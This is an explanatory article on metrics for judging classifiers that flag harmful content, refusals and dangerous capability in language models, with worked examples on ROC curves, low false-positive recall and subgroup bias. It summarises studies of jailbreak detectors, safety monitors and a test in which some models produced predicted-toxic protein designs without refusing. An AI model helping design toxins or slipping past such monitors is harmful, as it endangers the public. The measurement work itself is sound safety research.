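# Evaluation metrics for classifiers of harmful content, refusal and dangerous capability

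## Harm classifiers, their scores and the four outcomes of a decision

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use binary classifiers, which choose between two classes. These classifiers detect harmful text, a model's refusal of a request, or dangerous skills in fields such as biology and cyber attack. The class that a classifier is meant to detect is called its positive class, so a positive case is usually a harmful exchange between a user and a model.

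Most of these classifiers give each case a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flag the case if the score reaches a threshold. Evaluation metrics measure how well the scores and the resulting decisions match the truth. There are many metrics, and a classifier can do well on one and badly on another, especially when harmful cases are rare.

### What the classifiers look for

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. The guard reads either the user's prompt alone or the prompt with the reply, then gives a binary verdict and, if the verdict is "unsafe", a category of harm. The application can then reject the prompt or block the reply. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example.

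Running a second language model over every exchange is expensive, and an activation probe avoids most of that cost. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works out its next word, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect prompts that ask for help with cyber attacks. These prompts are hard to detect because they closely resemble requests from people who defend networks for a living. The best probes did about as well as a full Gemini model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

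A judge is a classifier that measures a model's behaviour. Researchers cannot read every reply to find out how often a model refuses, so they use a judge for which a refusal is the positive case. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) compared seven instruments on 2,250 human-labelled replies. The best, GuardReasoner-8B, agreed with the human label 95.1% of the time. Papers can define refusal differently, so their refusal rates may not be comparable. For one of its measures, *Which Words a Model Fears* counts as a refusal any reply in which the assistant says that it cannot or will not help, even if it then helps. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) instead gives its judge a third label, "ambiguous", for replies that neither refuse nor answer.

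Classifiers for dangerous capability look for content that could give someone real help towards a weapon or an attack. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent describes two that are used in sequence. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model checks whether the content belongs to one of several categories of biological threat, which determines whether the user may see it.

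### Blocking traffic and measuring a model

How much harm a blocking classifier's mistakes do depends on what happens after a flag. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. A probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to make the final decision, and flags 0.05% of queries for refusal. A false alarm from the probe only uses a little computing time, while one from the whole system denies a user an answer. Developers can therefore let the probe flag exchanges a hundred times as often as they would tolerate in the final decision.

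When a classifier is used for measurement, its errors can make a published number wrong, but they do not deny anyone an answer. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested the model without system-level safeguards to learn how the model itself behaves. It also picked conversations that earlier models had handled poorly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

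Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, measured dangerous capability in 32 language models with a chain of classifiers. They sent each model 631 requests to design a toxic protein. A refusal judge removed the refusals, and biological prediction tools then checked whether each proposed protein looked natural and was likely to be toxic. Ten models refused nothing, yet the share of their replies that passed every check ranged from 0.0% to 24.4% across models. A refusal judge alone could not have revealed this difference. The checks are computer predictions and not laboratory tests, as Quan and colleagues stress, so the figures rank models by predicted rather than proven harm.

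The same software can serve as a guard model and as a refusal judge. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the guard model WildGuard to judge refusals. How much an error matters depends on the use. A missed refusal and a false one cancel out in a published refusal rate, but a chatbot that wrongly blocks a student doesn't make up for having helped an attacker.

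### From a written label to a score

A guard model answers with a word, and a word is not a score. The score comes from the step just before the word appears. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Liu and colleagues keep only the logits *z* of the two label tokens and renormalise:

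score = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. If "unsafe" has a logit of 5 and "safe" a logit of 2, the score is e³ / (e³ + 1), or about 0.95. The score can also be computed from probabilities. If the model gives "unsafe" 0.57 and "safe" 0.03, with the remaining 0.40 spread over tokens that are not labels, the score ignores the 0.40 and is 0.57 / 0.60, or 0.95.

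Other methods can give different scores. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) takes the probability *p* of the first token that the guard writes, and uses *p* as the score if the token is "unsafe" and 1 − *p* if it is "safe". In the case just described, that gives 0.57 instead of 0.95. The two methods agree only when the two labels together have nearly all the probability. *Granite Guardian* (2024), whose guard answers "Yes" or "No", adds up the probabilities of the different spellings of each answer among the most likely tokens. The guard in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) calculates how well each label would explain the text and classifies by the difference, without using a verdict token.

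A probe needs no such step because its output is already a number. A developer can instead prompt an ordinary language model for a verdict and read only the answer, as Kramár and colleagues did for their comparison. This gives a decision without a score, so there is no threshold to adjust.

### Thresholds and the four outcomes

A guard model that outputs the more likely of its two labels has an implicit threshold of 0.5. Developers often choose a different one. The Bangla-language guard in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) refuses a prompt whose unsafe score is at least 0.43, and has a second setting of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts. With the same model, the first setting allows a prompt that scores 0.40 and the second refuses it. *PGuard* (2026) sets separate thresholds for queries and responses.

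In most of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They call this calibration, but from here on the word has its statistical meaning, which is agreement between scores read as probabilities and observed frequencies.

A small invented example makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Twelve exchanges, four of them harmful (H) and eight benign (B), have these scores:

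| Score | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | H | B | H | H | B | H | B | B | B | B | B | B |

Any threshold sorts the exchanges into four groups. A harmful exchange that the classifier flags is a true positive, and one that it passes is a false negative, or miss. A benign exchange that it flags is a false positive, or false alarm, and one that it passes is a true negative. The table of these four counts is the confusion matrix. Writing TP, FN, FP and TN for the counts, the main rates are:

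- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags.
- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign exchanges that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged exchanges that are truly harmful.
- Flag rate = (TP + FP) / all exchanges.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / all exchanges, the share that is truly harmful, whatever the classifier does.

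The first example, with twelve exchanges and a base rate of one in three, is very unlike the traffic of a chatbot. A second invented example, which is closer, has a million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful, and a classifier with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%.

| | Twelve exchanges, threshold 0.5 | Twelve exchanges, threshold 0.8 | One million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 4 | 3 | 900 |
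| Misses | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| False alarms | 2 | 1 | 9,990 |
| True negatives | 6 | 7 | 989,010 |
| Recall | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| FPR | 25% | 12.5% | 1% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 75% | 8.3% |
| Flag rate | 50% | 33.3% | 1.09% |
| Base rate | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy | 83.3% | 83.3% | 98.99% |

The precision in the last column is only 8.3%, despite a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%, because the base rate of harmful exchanges is so low. The classifier correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign ones.

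Developers rarely publish all of these rates, and the others can seldom be worked out from one. Cunningham and colleagues' flag rate of 0.05% means that false alarms are rare, since there cannot be more false alarms than flags. It doesn't determine recall, but it can limit it. On traffic like that of the million exchanges, a flag rate of 0.05% would produce 500 flags, which could catch at most half of the 1,000 harmful exchanges. OpenAI reports both recall and precision for its two biological classifiers. The topical classifier had a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737, at a threshold chosen to catch at least 95% of biology. On deliberately hard examples, the reasoning monitor had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647, so it missed about one in six of the dangerous items, and about a third of its flags were wrong. OpenAI says that it accepted lower precision to get higher recall.

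The builders of a test set choose its base rate, but the base rate of real traffic is hard to find out. Chu and colleagues put together 18,134 Taiwanese prompts, 7.18% of them unsafe, and say that this reflects the natural distribution, though their own counts suggest a much lower rate. A language model wrote 633 of the 1,302 unsafe prompts, and another 621 came from an online gossip forum. Among 21,012 distinct prompts that people had typed to a chatbot, annotators found 48 unsafe ones, or 0.23%. They read only the 930 that automatic filters had picked out, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. For the final test, Chu and colleagues raised the unsafe share to 20%.

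### Why accuracy fails

Accuracy is the share of exchanges that the classifier gets right, (TP + TN) / all exchanges. It is of little use for rare harms, though it is the most natural measure.

In the same million exchanges, a classifier that flags nothing is wrong only about the 1,000 harmful ones, so it is 99.9% accurate. The classifier that catches 900 of them is 98.99% accurate. The useful classifier scores lower because accuracy weights false alarms and misses equally, and there are many more harmless exchanges to flag wrongly than harmful ones to miss.

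Accuracy can mislead even when harmful cases are common. On the twelve exchanges, accuracy is 83.3% at both thresholds, although the classifier misses no harmful exchanges at 0.5 and a quarter of them at 0.8. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports 68% accuracy for a refusal judge that searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", although the judge found only 36% of the refusals.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases in the test. In 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, and gave its accuracy as 96%. The fuller results were a recall of 94.8%, no false alarms and an accuracy of 96.2%. If misses were the only errors, about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful, because the classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts but got only 3.8% of all prompts wrong. A classifier that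 flagged everything would have scored 73% on that test. If only one exchange in a thousand were harmful, the same recall and FPR would give an accuracy of 99.995%. Recall and the FPR describe the classifier better than either accuracy figure, because they don't depend on the share of harmful prompts. The FPR of zero came from a test on synthetic prompts, a little over 300 in all according to FedScoop. On live traffic the classifier did flag some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East.

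### Ranking, threshold and probability

Which metric should replace accuracy depends on what one wants to know, since a classifier can do well in one respect and badly in another.

One test of a score is whether it ranks harmful exchanges above benign ones. On the twelve exchanges it mostly does, but the benign exchange at 0.97 outranks three of the four harmful ones. No threshold can fix this, because any threshold low enough to catch the harmful exchange at 0.95 also produces a false alarm on the benign one at 0.97.

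The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 catches one more harmful exchange and adds one more false alarm. That is worthwhile if a flag only sends the exchange to a second classifier, but it may not be if a flag cuts off a paying customer.

Scores can be used as probabilities only if they match how often exchanges turn out to be harmful, so that nine in ten exchanges with a score of 0.9 are harmful. A classifier can rank exchanges well and have a well-placed threshold without meeting this condition. If all twelve scores and the threshold of 0.8 were divided by ten, the order would stay the same, the classifier would flag the same four exchanges, and every rate in the table would be unchanged. But the highest score would be 0.099, and a developer who used the scores to send human reviewers every exchange with at least a 20% chance of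 harm would send them nothing.

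## ROC curves and the area beneath them

Recall and the false positive rate describe a classifier at one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, so a developer can see all the trade-offs before choosing one. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes the plot in a single number.

### Drawing the curve

For the twelve exchanges, the curve starts at a threshold above 0.99, where the classifier flags nothing and recall and the FPR are both zero. As the threshold drops past one exchange at a time, each of the four harmful exchanges adds a quarter to recall and moves the curve up, while each of the eight benign ones adds an eighth to the FPR and moves the curve to the right.

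| Threshold | Newly flagged | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.99 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | harmful | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.97 | benign | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | harmful | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | harmful | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | benign | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | harmful | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.40 | benign | 0.375 | 1 |
| 0.02 | the last five, all benign | 1 | 1 |

A perfect classifier's curve would go straight up to a recall of 1 and then straight across. Random scores would, on average, give the diagonal where recall equals the FPR. The curve here lies between the two. The area beneath it is the sum of three rectangles, 0.125 × 0.25 + 0.125 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875.

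### The area as a count of pairs

AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The twelve exchanges form 4 × 8 = 32 harmful-benign pairs. The harmful exchange at 0.99 outscores all eight benign ones, those at 0.95 and 0.90 outscore seven each, and the one at 0.60 outscores six. The harmful exchange therefore scores higher in 28 of the 32 pairs, which again gives an AUROC of 0.875.

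The area under the curve equals the share of correctly ordered pairs because the plot divides into 32 equal cells, one for each pair. Each benign exchange has its own column, and the height of the curve there is the share of harmful exchanges that score above that benign exchange. The cells under the curve are therefore the pairs in which the harmful exchange scores higher.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a third way to compute the area. The threshold is set at each harmful exchange's score in turn, and the average of the resulting FPRs is subtracted from 1. Here the four FPRs are 0, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.25. Their average is 0.125, so the area is 0.875.

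McDermott and colleagues also prove that swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they stand. The example has two such mistakes, 0.97 with 0.95 and 0.70 with 0.60, and correcting either adds 1/32. But the two corrections aren't equally useful to a developer who can tolerate no false alarms. The upper one doubles the recall available at an FPR of zero, from 25% to 50%, while the lower one leaves it at 25%. (AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does give more credit for the upper one.)

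The usual rule counts a pair with tied scores as half right. If the benign exchange at 0.97 had scored 0.95, it would tie with a harmful one, and AUROC would be 28.5/32, or 0.891. At that score, the curve would move diagonally up and to the right. Some formulas leave this rule out. *Exploring Self-Supervised Audio Models for Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection* (2025), on detecting faulty machines by their sound, counts only pairs in which the anomalous recording scores strictly higher than the normal one. A detector that gave every recording the same score would get 0 under that formula and 0.5 under the usual rule.

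Ties matter most when a model returns only a verdict, since every exchange then has one of two scores. With verdicts taken at a threshold of 0.8, the twelve exchanges give 21 correct pairs, 10 ties and 1 wrong pair, so AUROC is 26/32, or 0.8125. This equals the balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall (0.75) and one minus the FPR (0.875). An AUROC computed from verdicts does not measure performance at any other threshold.

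### What AUROC leaves out

Halving all twelve scores leaves AUROC at 0.875, because AUROC depends only on which member of each pair scores higher, and halving doesn't change that. The same is true of any strictly increasing function, meaning one that always gives a higher output for a higher score. The whole ROC curve also stays the same, since the threshold can be halved along with the scores.

ROC curves can compare classifiers whose scores are on different scales. A probe's scores might run from −20 to 20 and a guard model's from 0 to 1, and neither set needs to be converted.

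AUROC does not measure whether a classifier's scores are accurate as probabilities. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) corrected the overconfidence of six general-purpose language models used as moderators by dividing each model's logit difference by a constant. This cut their calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It did not change any verdicts or the order of the scores, so each model's AUROC would have stayed the same.

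AUROC also doesn't measure whether the threshold in use is sensible. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. One was Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. On ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit hate speech, it had the second-highest AUROC of the five, 0.829, but missed 75.4% of the toxic texts. Its FPR was only 1.2%, so the threshold was probably far too high for this material.

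*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) reports a similar problem for guard models that screen instructions to robots. The guards had AUROCs of 0.98 to 1.00 on one set of harmful instructions, but thresholds chosen on ordinary chat prompts worked poorly. Resetting the thresholds using 71 harmless robot instructions corrected most of the problem. A threshold that used to work can also stop working even though AUROC has barely changed.

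Now suppose that benign exchanges become ten times as common, with each of the eight replaced by ten copies. There are then 80 benign exchanges and still four harmful ones. Every pair becomes ten pairs with the same outcome, so AUROC is 280/320, which is still 0.875. The ROC curve doesn't change either, because recall uses only the harmful exchanges, and the false alarms and the benign total, whose ratio is the FPR, both grow tenfold.

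AUROC can therefore be compared between a test set that is half harmful and one that is 1% harmful, provided that each class contains the same kind of material in both. But precision at a threshold of 0.8 falls from 3 in 4 to 3 in 13 as the number of false alarms rises from one to ten. With the 999,000 benign exchanges of the earlier example, the ROC curve would be the same, but the classifier would raise about 125,000 false alarms while catching 750 harmful exchanges.

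The proviso about the same kind of material is a strong one. Adding eight very easy benign exchanges, such as recipe requests that all score near zero, raises AUROC to 60/64, or 0.94, though the classifier is no better. The choice of harmful cases matters as much. On another set of harmful robot instructions, with the same harmless ones, the guards in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* had AUROCs of only 0.74 to 0.96. AUROC depends on the test set as well as the classifier, and a high value may only mean that the test was easy.

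### When the curves cross

If one classifier's ROC curve lies entirely above another's, the first classifier is better at every FPR. Often the curves cross, and then the classifier with the higher AUROC can be the worse choice at a given FPR.

Two invented classifiers, X and Y, have recalls of 20% and 60% respectively at an FPR of 1%. At an FPR of 10%, X has a recall of 90% and Y has a recall of 70%. Straight lines through each classifier's points, from the origin to the top right corner, give ROC curves that cross at an FPR of 7%. The AUROC is 0.906 for X and 0.827 for Y.

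A developer who picked X for its AUROC and then set the FPR at 1% would have chosen the much worse classifier. On the million exchanges, both classifiers would raise 9,990 false alarms, but X would catch 200 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges and Y would catch 600. X has the higher AUROC because it catches more harmful exchanges than Y at FPRs that would make a chatbot unusable.

Real safety classifiers show this sort of trade-off. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found that letting a model reason before giving a verdict raised accuracy but lowered recall at an FPR of 1%, and that reasoning performed better only at higher FPRs.

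### Looking only at low false positive rates

Chegini and colleagues base their case for testing at low FPRs on privacy research. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that try to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. The positive cases are the training examples, or "members". An attacker who identifies a few members with near certainty violates their privacy, but learns very little by guessing slightly better than chance about every example.

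Carlini and colleagues showed that average measures can rank attacks in the wrong order. A simple attack, which guesses that an example is a member of the training set if the model fits it well, had a balanced accuracy of 60%. But its recall was zero at an FPR of 0.1%, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. It was good at recognising non-members, which is of little use to an attacker. An attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about every other example does real damage, yet Carlini and colleagues put its AUROC at about 51%. Counting pairs gives an even lower figure, 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5, or 50.05%.

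AUROC averages recall over all FPRs, most of which are irrelevant. FPRs above 50% make up half the width of the plot and more than half of the area under the curve, since recall is highest there. For harm classifiers, only a tiny part of the range is useful. If a developer can accept an FPR of at most 0.1%, the FPRs up to that limit contribute no more than 0.001 to the AUROC, which is lost when the figure is rounded to two decimals.

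Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting recall at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and always showing the full ROC curve with logarithmic axes. On a logarithmic FPR axis, the stretch from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the stretch from 1% to 10%, so readers can see differences that an ordinary plot squeezes against its left edge. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so whoever draws the plot has to choose the FPR where it starts.

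Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve within a chosen range of FPRs. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) recommends it for uses such as detecting malicious software, where false alarms disrupt people's work. Dividing the area by the width of the range gives the average recall over that range.

Partial AUROC can also be computed by counting pairs. For FPRs from 0 to 25%, only the highest-scoring quarter of the benign exchanges is counted, which in the example means the two scored 0.97 and 0.70. They form eight pairs with the harmful exchanges, and four of these are in the right order, so the normalised partial AUROC is 0.5. This is far below the full AUROC of 0.875 but well above the 0.125 expected by chance over this range. FPRs up to 10% would cover less than one of the eight benign exchanges, so partial AUROC over a narrow range needs many benign cases.

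One can also measure the area on the logarithmic plot. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) does this for probes that detect harmful intent, over FPRs from 0.1% to 10%. Its reasons are that ordinary AUROC gives too much weight to high FPRs, while recall at a single FPR is often too noisy. For X and Y the measures come out as follows, with each area divided by the width of its range:

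| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.906 | 0.827 |
| Partial AUROC, FPR 0 to 20% | 0.705 | 0.666 |
| Partial AUROC, FPR 0 to 10% | 0.505 | 0.615 |
| Logarithmic AUROC, FPR 0.1% to 10% | 0.252 | 0.433 |
| Recall at an FPR of 1% | 0.20 | 0.60 |

X has the higher partial AUROC if the range ends at 20%, and Y does if it ends at 10%. Evaluators should choose the range before seeing the results, based on how many false alarms the application can tolerate. *LeakBoost* (2026), another study of membership inference, uses partial AUROC and recall at low FPRs as its main measures and gives the full AUROC only for comparison with older work.

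### Errors that fall on one group

A pooled AUROC can also hide errors that fall mostly on texts about one group of people. Toxicity classifiers learn from online comments, where words such as "gay" and "Muslim" often appear in abuse, and they can treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduces three measures to detect such errors. Each is an ordinary AUROC on part of the test set, which is divided into the subgroup (texts that mention the group) and the background (all other texts).

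- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and benign texts within the subgroup.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic texts from the background with benign texts from the subgroup. It is low when harmless mentions of the group score above real abuse elsewhere.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares benign texts from the background with toxic texts from the subgroup. It is low when abuse that mentions the group scores below harmless texts elsewhere.

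Here is an invented test set of 125 texts:

| | Benign | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 95 texts scoring 0.1 | 20 texts scoring 0.6 |
| Mentions the group | 5 texts scoring 0.7 | 5 texts scoring 0.9 |

The 100 benign and 25 toxic texts form 2,500 benign–toxic pairs. The classifier misorders only the 5 × 20 = 100 pairs that match a harmless mention of the group with background abuse. The pooled AUROC is therefore 2,400/2,500, or 0.96, which looks excellent. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1, but BPSN AUC is 0 because it is computed on only the 100 misordered pairs. Any single threshold that catches the background abuse also flags every harmless text about the group.

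Borkan and colleagues found a milder form of this in the first version of Perspective API's toxicity model. They tested it on short template sentences covering 50 identity terms, half of them toxic sentences. For "homosexual", subgroup AUC was 0.98 and BPSN AUC was 0.43. The model could tell toxic sentences containing the word from harmless sentences containing it, but more than half the time it scored a harmless sentence with the word higher than a toxic sentence without it. A later version, trained with additional harmless examples, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91. On real comments, the improvement was mostly limited to short ones.

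Like AUROC, these measures do not depend on the threshold. If the five harmless texts in the table scored 0.5 instead of 0.7, all three measures would be perfect, but a threshold of 0.4 would still flag all five and no other benign text. To detect such cases, Borkan and colleagues added the "average equality gap", which compares the scores of benign texts about the group with those of other benign texts, and does the same for toxic texts. The gap is zero when neither set tends to score higher. For the benign texts here, it would be 0.5, its maximum.

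Researchers still use the three AUCs on hate-speech classifiers, as in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), but they don't seem to use them much on guard models. Recent audits of moderation systems have compared groups in other ways. Hartmann and colleagues used pinned AUC, an older measure computed on a group's texts mixed with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset. On ToxiGen, Google's moderation service had a pinned AUC of 0.76 for texts about women, 0.49 for texts about Jewish people and 0.41 for texts about disabled people. The pooled figure was 0.65. Borkan and colleagues had abandoned pinned AUC because it changes with the share of toxic texts in each group. Hartmann and colleagues avoided that problem by balancing toxic and non-toxic texts within each group, but a low pinned AUC still doesn't show which kind of pair the classifier ranked wrongly.

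Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, ran four moderation services on the comments that Borkan's team had collected and compared flag rates between groups at a threshold of 0.5. OpenAI's service had the largest gaps, especially for sexual orientation. Such gaps are hard to interpret. Comments that mention homosexual people are toxic 28.4% of the time in the full dataset, compared with 8.0% for all comments, so even a perfect classifier would flag them more often. Raising the threshold to 0.7 improved some results and worsened others.

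A group can also do badly in any of these comparisons because its texts in the test set are harder. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, removed that possibility by using 421 sentence templates and changing only the group named. All four language models they tested had a balanced accuracy above 0.95, but two missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Most of the differences in false alarms disappeared with the matched sentences, and Wang and Song traced them to reclaimed slurs, which the full test set includes for only some groups. A low BPSN AUC on real comments could have a similar cause, so the test is worth repeating with matched sentences before attributing the low score to the classifier.

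## Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A classifier in use has one threshold, so it occupies one point on its ROC curve. Recall at a fixed false positive rate (FPR), the measure Carlini and colleagues recommend, describes such a point directly. The evaluator chooses the highest FPR acceptable for the application and measures the share of harmful exchanges the classifier catches within that limit. Many papers write this as "TPR@FPR=1%", where TPR is the true positive rate, another name for recall.

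### Finding the threshold

The number of false alarms allowed, *k*, is the number of benign exchanges multiplied by the permitted FPR, rounded down. The threshold is just above the (*k* + 1)th-highest benign score. Recall is then the share of harmful exchanges that score at or above the threshold.

On the twelve exchanges, the highest benign scores are 0.97, 0.70 and 0.40. At an FPR of zero the threshold must lie above 0.97, and only the harmful exchange at 0.99 clears it, so recall is 1 in 4. One false alarm among eight benign exchanges is an FPR of 12.5%, the smallest non-zero value possible here. The threshold can then drop to just above 0.70, and recall rises to 3 in 4. A limit of 1% would allow 0.08 false alarms, which rounds down to none, so recall at an FPR of 1% is again 1 in 4. (Testing a limit of 1% properly takes at least 100 benign cases, and in practice many more.)

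The threshold depends only on benign examples. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, define it as a quantile of the benign scores, so for a limit of 1% it is the score that 99% of benign prompts do not exceed. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set the thresholds of seven classifiers this way, so that each flagged 1% of the same 10,000 benign WildChat prompts. A developer can therefore choose a threshold before collecting any harmful examples, but the limit will hold only on traffic that resembles the benign sample.

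The rates should come from counting cases. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails that compare texts for similarity, examined public code that instead drew a straight line between neighbouring thresholds. On the twelve exchanges, that method would give an FPR of 18.75% at a threshold of 0.8, halfway between 12.5% (at 0.90) and 25% (at 0.70). That is equivalent to one and a half false alarms, when the true number is one. The error can be much larger. For one classifier, the code gave an FPR of 50.0%, while counting gave 1.5% (23 false alarms in 1,500 benign cases). Counting changed the FPR in 19 of the 21 configurations.

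### The price of a lower limit

On the million exchanges, an FPR of 1% means 9,990 false alarms and an FPR of 0.1% means 999. The classifier that catches 900 harmful exchanges at 1% might catch 600 at 0.1%. Tightening the limit would then avoid 8,991 false alarms and miss 300 more harmful exchanges, or about 30 false alarms avoided for each extra miss.

Real detectors can lose far more recall. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a language model's internal signals, on four models and twelve families of jailbreaks, with thresholds set on real users' prompts. The detector with the highest AUROC, 0.962 averaged over the twelve families, caught 74.2% of attacks at a false positive limit of 5% but only 17.4% at 1%. A simple linear probe on the same model had a lower AUROC, 0.938, but the best recall at 1%, 41.6%.

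Other tests give much better results. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that its guard caught 363 of 369 violations (98.4%), with one false alarm in 238 benign cases (an FPR of 0.42%). Those cases came from the domain the guard was built for, whereas the probe in the jailbreak study was tested on attacks that were not in its training data.

Like AUROC, recall at a fixed FPR depends on the choice of harmful cases. Karne worded each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of directness. At the same threshold, the guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. Karne also argues that evaluators should measure recall on the requests that the protected model would answer, since flagging a request that the model would refuse anyway prevents nothing. Four text guards flagged between 4% and 55% of the indirect requests that the model answered.

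### Reasoning before the verdict

Developers increasingly have a guard model write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Chegini and colleagues compared models with and without this step on safety classification, where the positive cases are unsafe prompts or replies, and hallucination detection, where they are answers that the accompanying source text does not support. They used nine test sets for safety, including ToxicChat, HarmBench and BeaverTails, and six for hallucinations.

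The study covers eleven models: five general-purpose models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, three trained to reason (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1), and three fine-tuned for one of the two tasks. Chegini and colleagues turned reasoning off by giving the reasoning models an empty thinking section. With reasoning on or off, they took the score from the logits of the two labels at the point where the verdict was due, and renormalised as Liu and colleagues do.

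Some of the results are below, averaged over the test sets with larger sets counting for more. The first figure in each cell is without reasoning and the second is with it.

| Task and model | Accuracy | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 76.9% / 80.6% | 0.884 / 0.855 | 40.0% / 13.8% | 62.6% / 46.0% |
| Safety, QwQ-32B | 80.4% / 80.6% | 0.872 / 0.858 | 31.7% / 8.1% | 59.1% / 40.2% |
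| Safety, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 81.9% / 80.2% | 0.894 / 0.880 | 39.9% / 22.3% | 63.4% / 54.9% |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4% / 81.9% | 0.885 / 0.886 | 32.6% / 30.4% | 62.3% / 59.7% |
| Hallucination, Lynx-8B (fine-tuned) | 71.9% / 83.0% | 0.843 / 0.876 | 46.5% / 35.4% | 59.0% / 60.5% |
| Hallucination, QwQ-32B | 81.4% / 85.8% | 0.889 / 0.921 | 51.8% / 39.2% | 65.6% / 69.1% |

Reasoning made the fine-tuned safety classifier more accurate but cut its recall at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% by almost two thirds. At an FPR of 0.1%, recall fell from 19.8% to 3.7%. Accuracy doesn't show this loss because it was measured at a threshold of 0.5, where the classifier with reasoning had an FPR of 15.3%. AUROC doesn't reliably show such losses either. With reasoning, Lynx-8B has higher accuracy, AUROC and recall at 5% FPR, but its recall at 1% FPR is 11 points lower.

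Chegini and colleagues describe the loss of recall at 1% as consistent across models and datasets, but their tables contain exceptions. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without. They suggest that this is because reasoning produced few false alarms on this set even at the ordinary threshold (2.4%), so a 1% limit reduced recall only slightly. K2-Think also had higher recall with reasoning on one of the safety sets, AegisSafetyTest (40.9% against 28.4%). Qwen2.5-14B lost only two points on safety overall. Reasoning did not always improve accuracy either, since DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate on safety when it reasoned.

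### Extreme scores and ties

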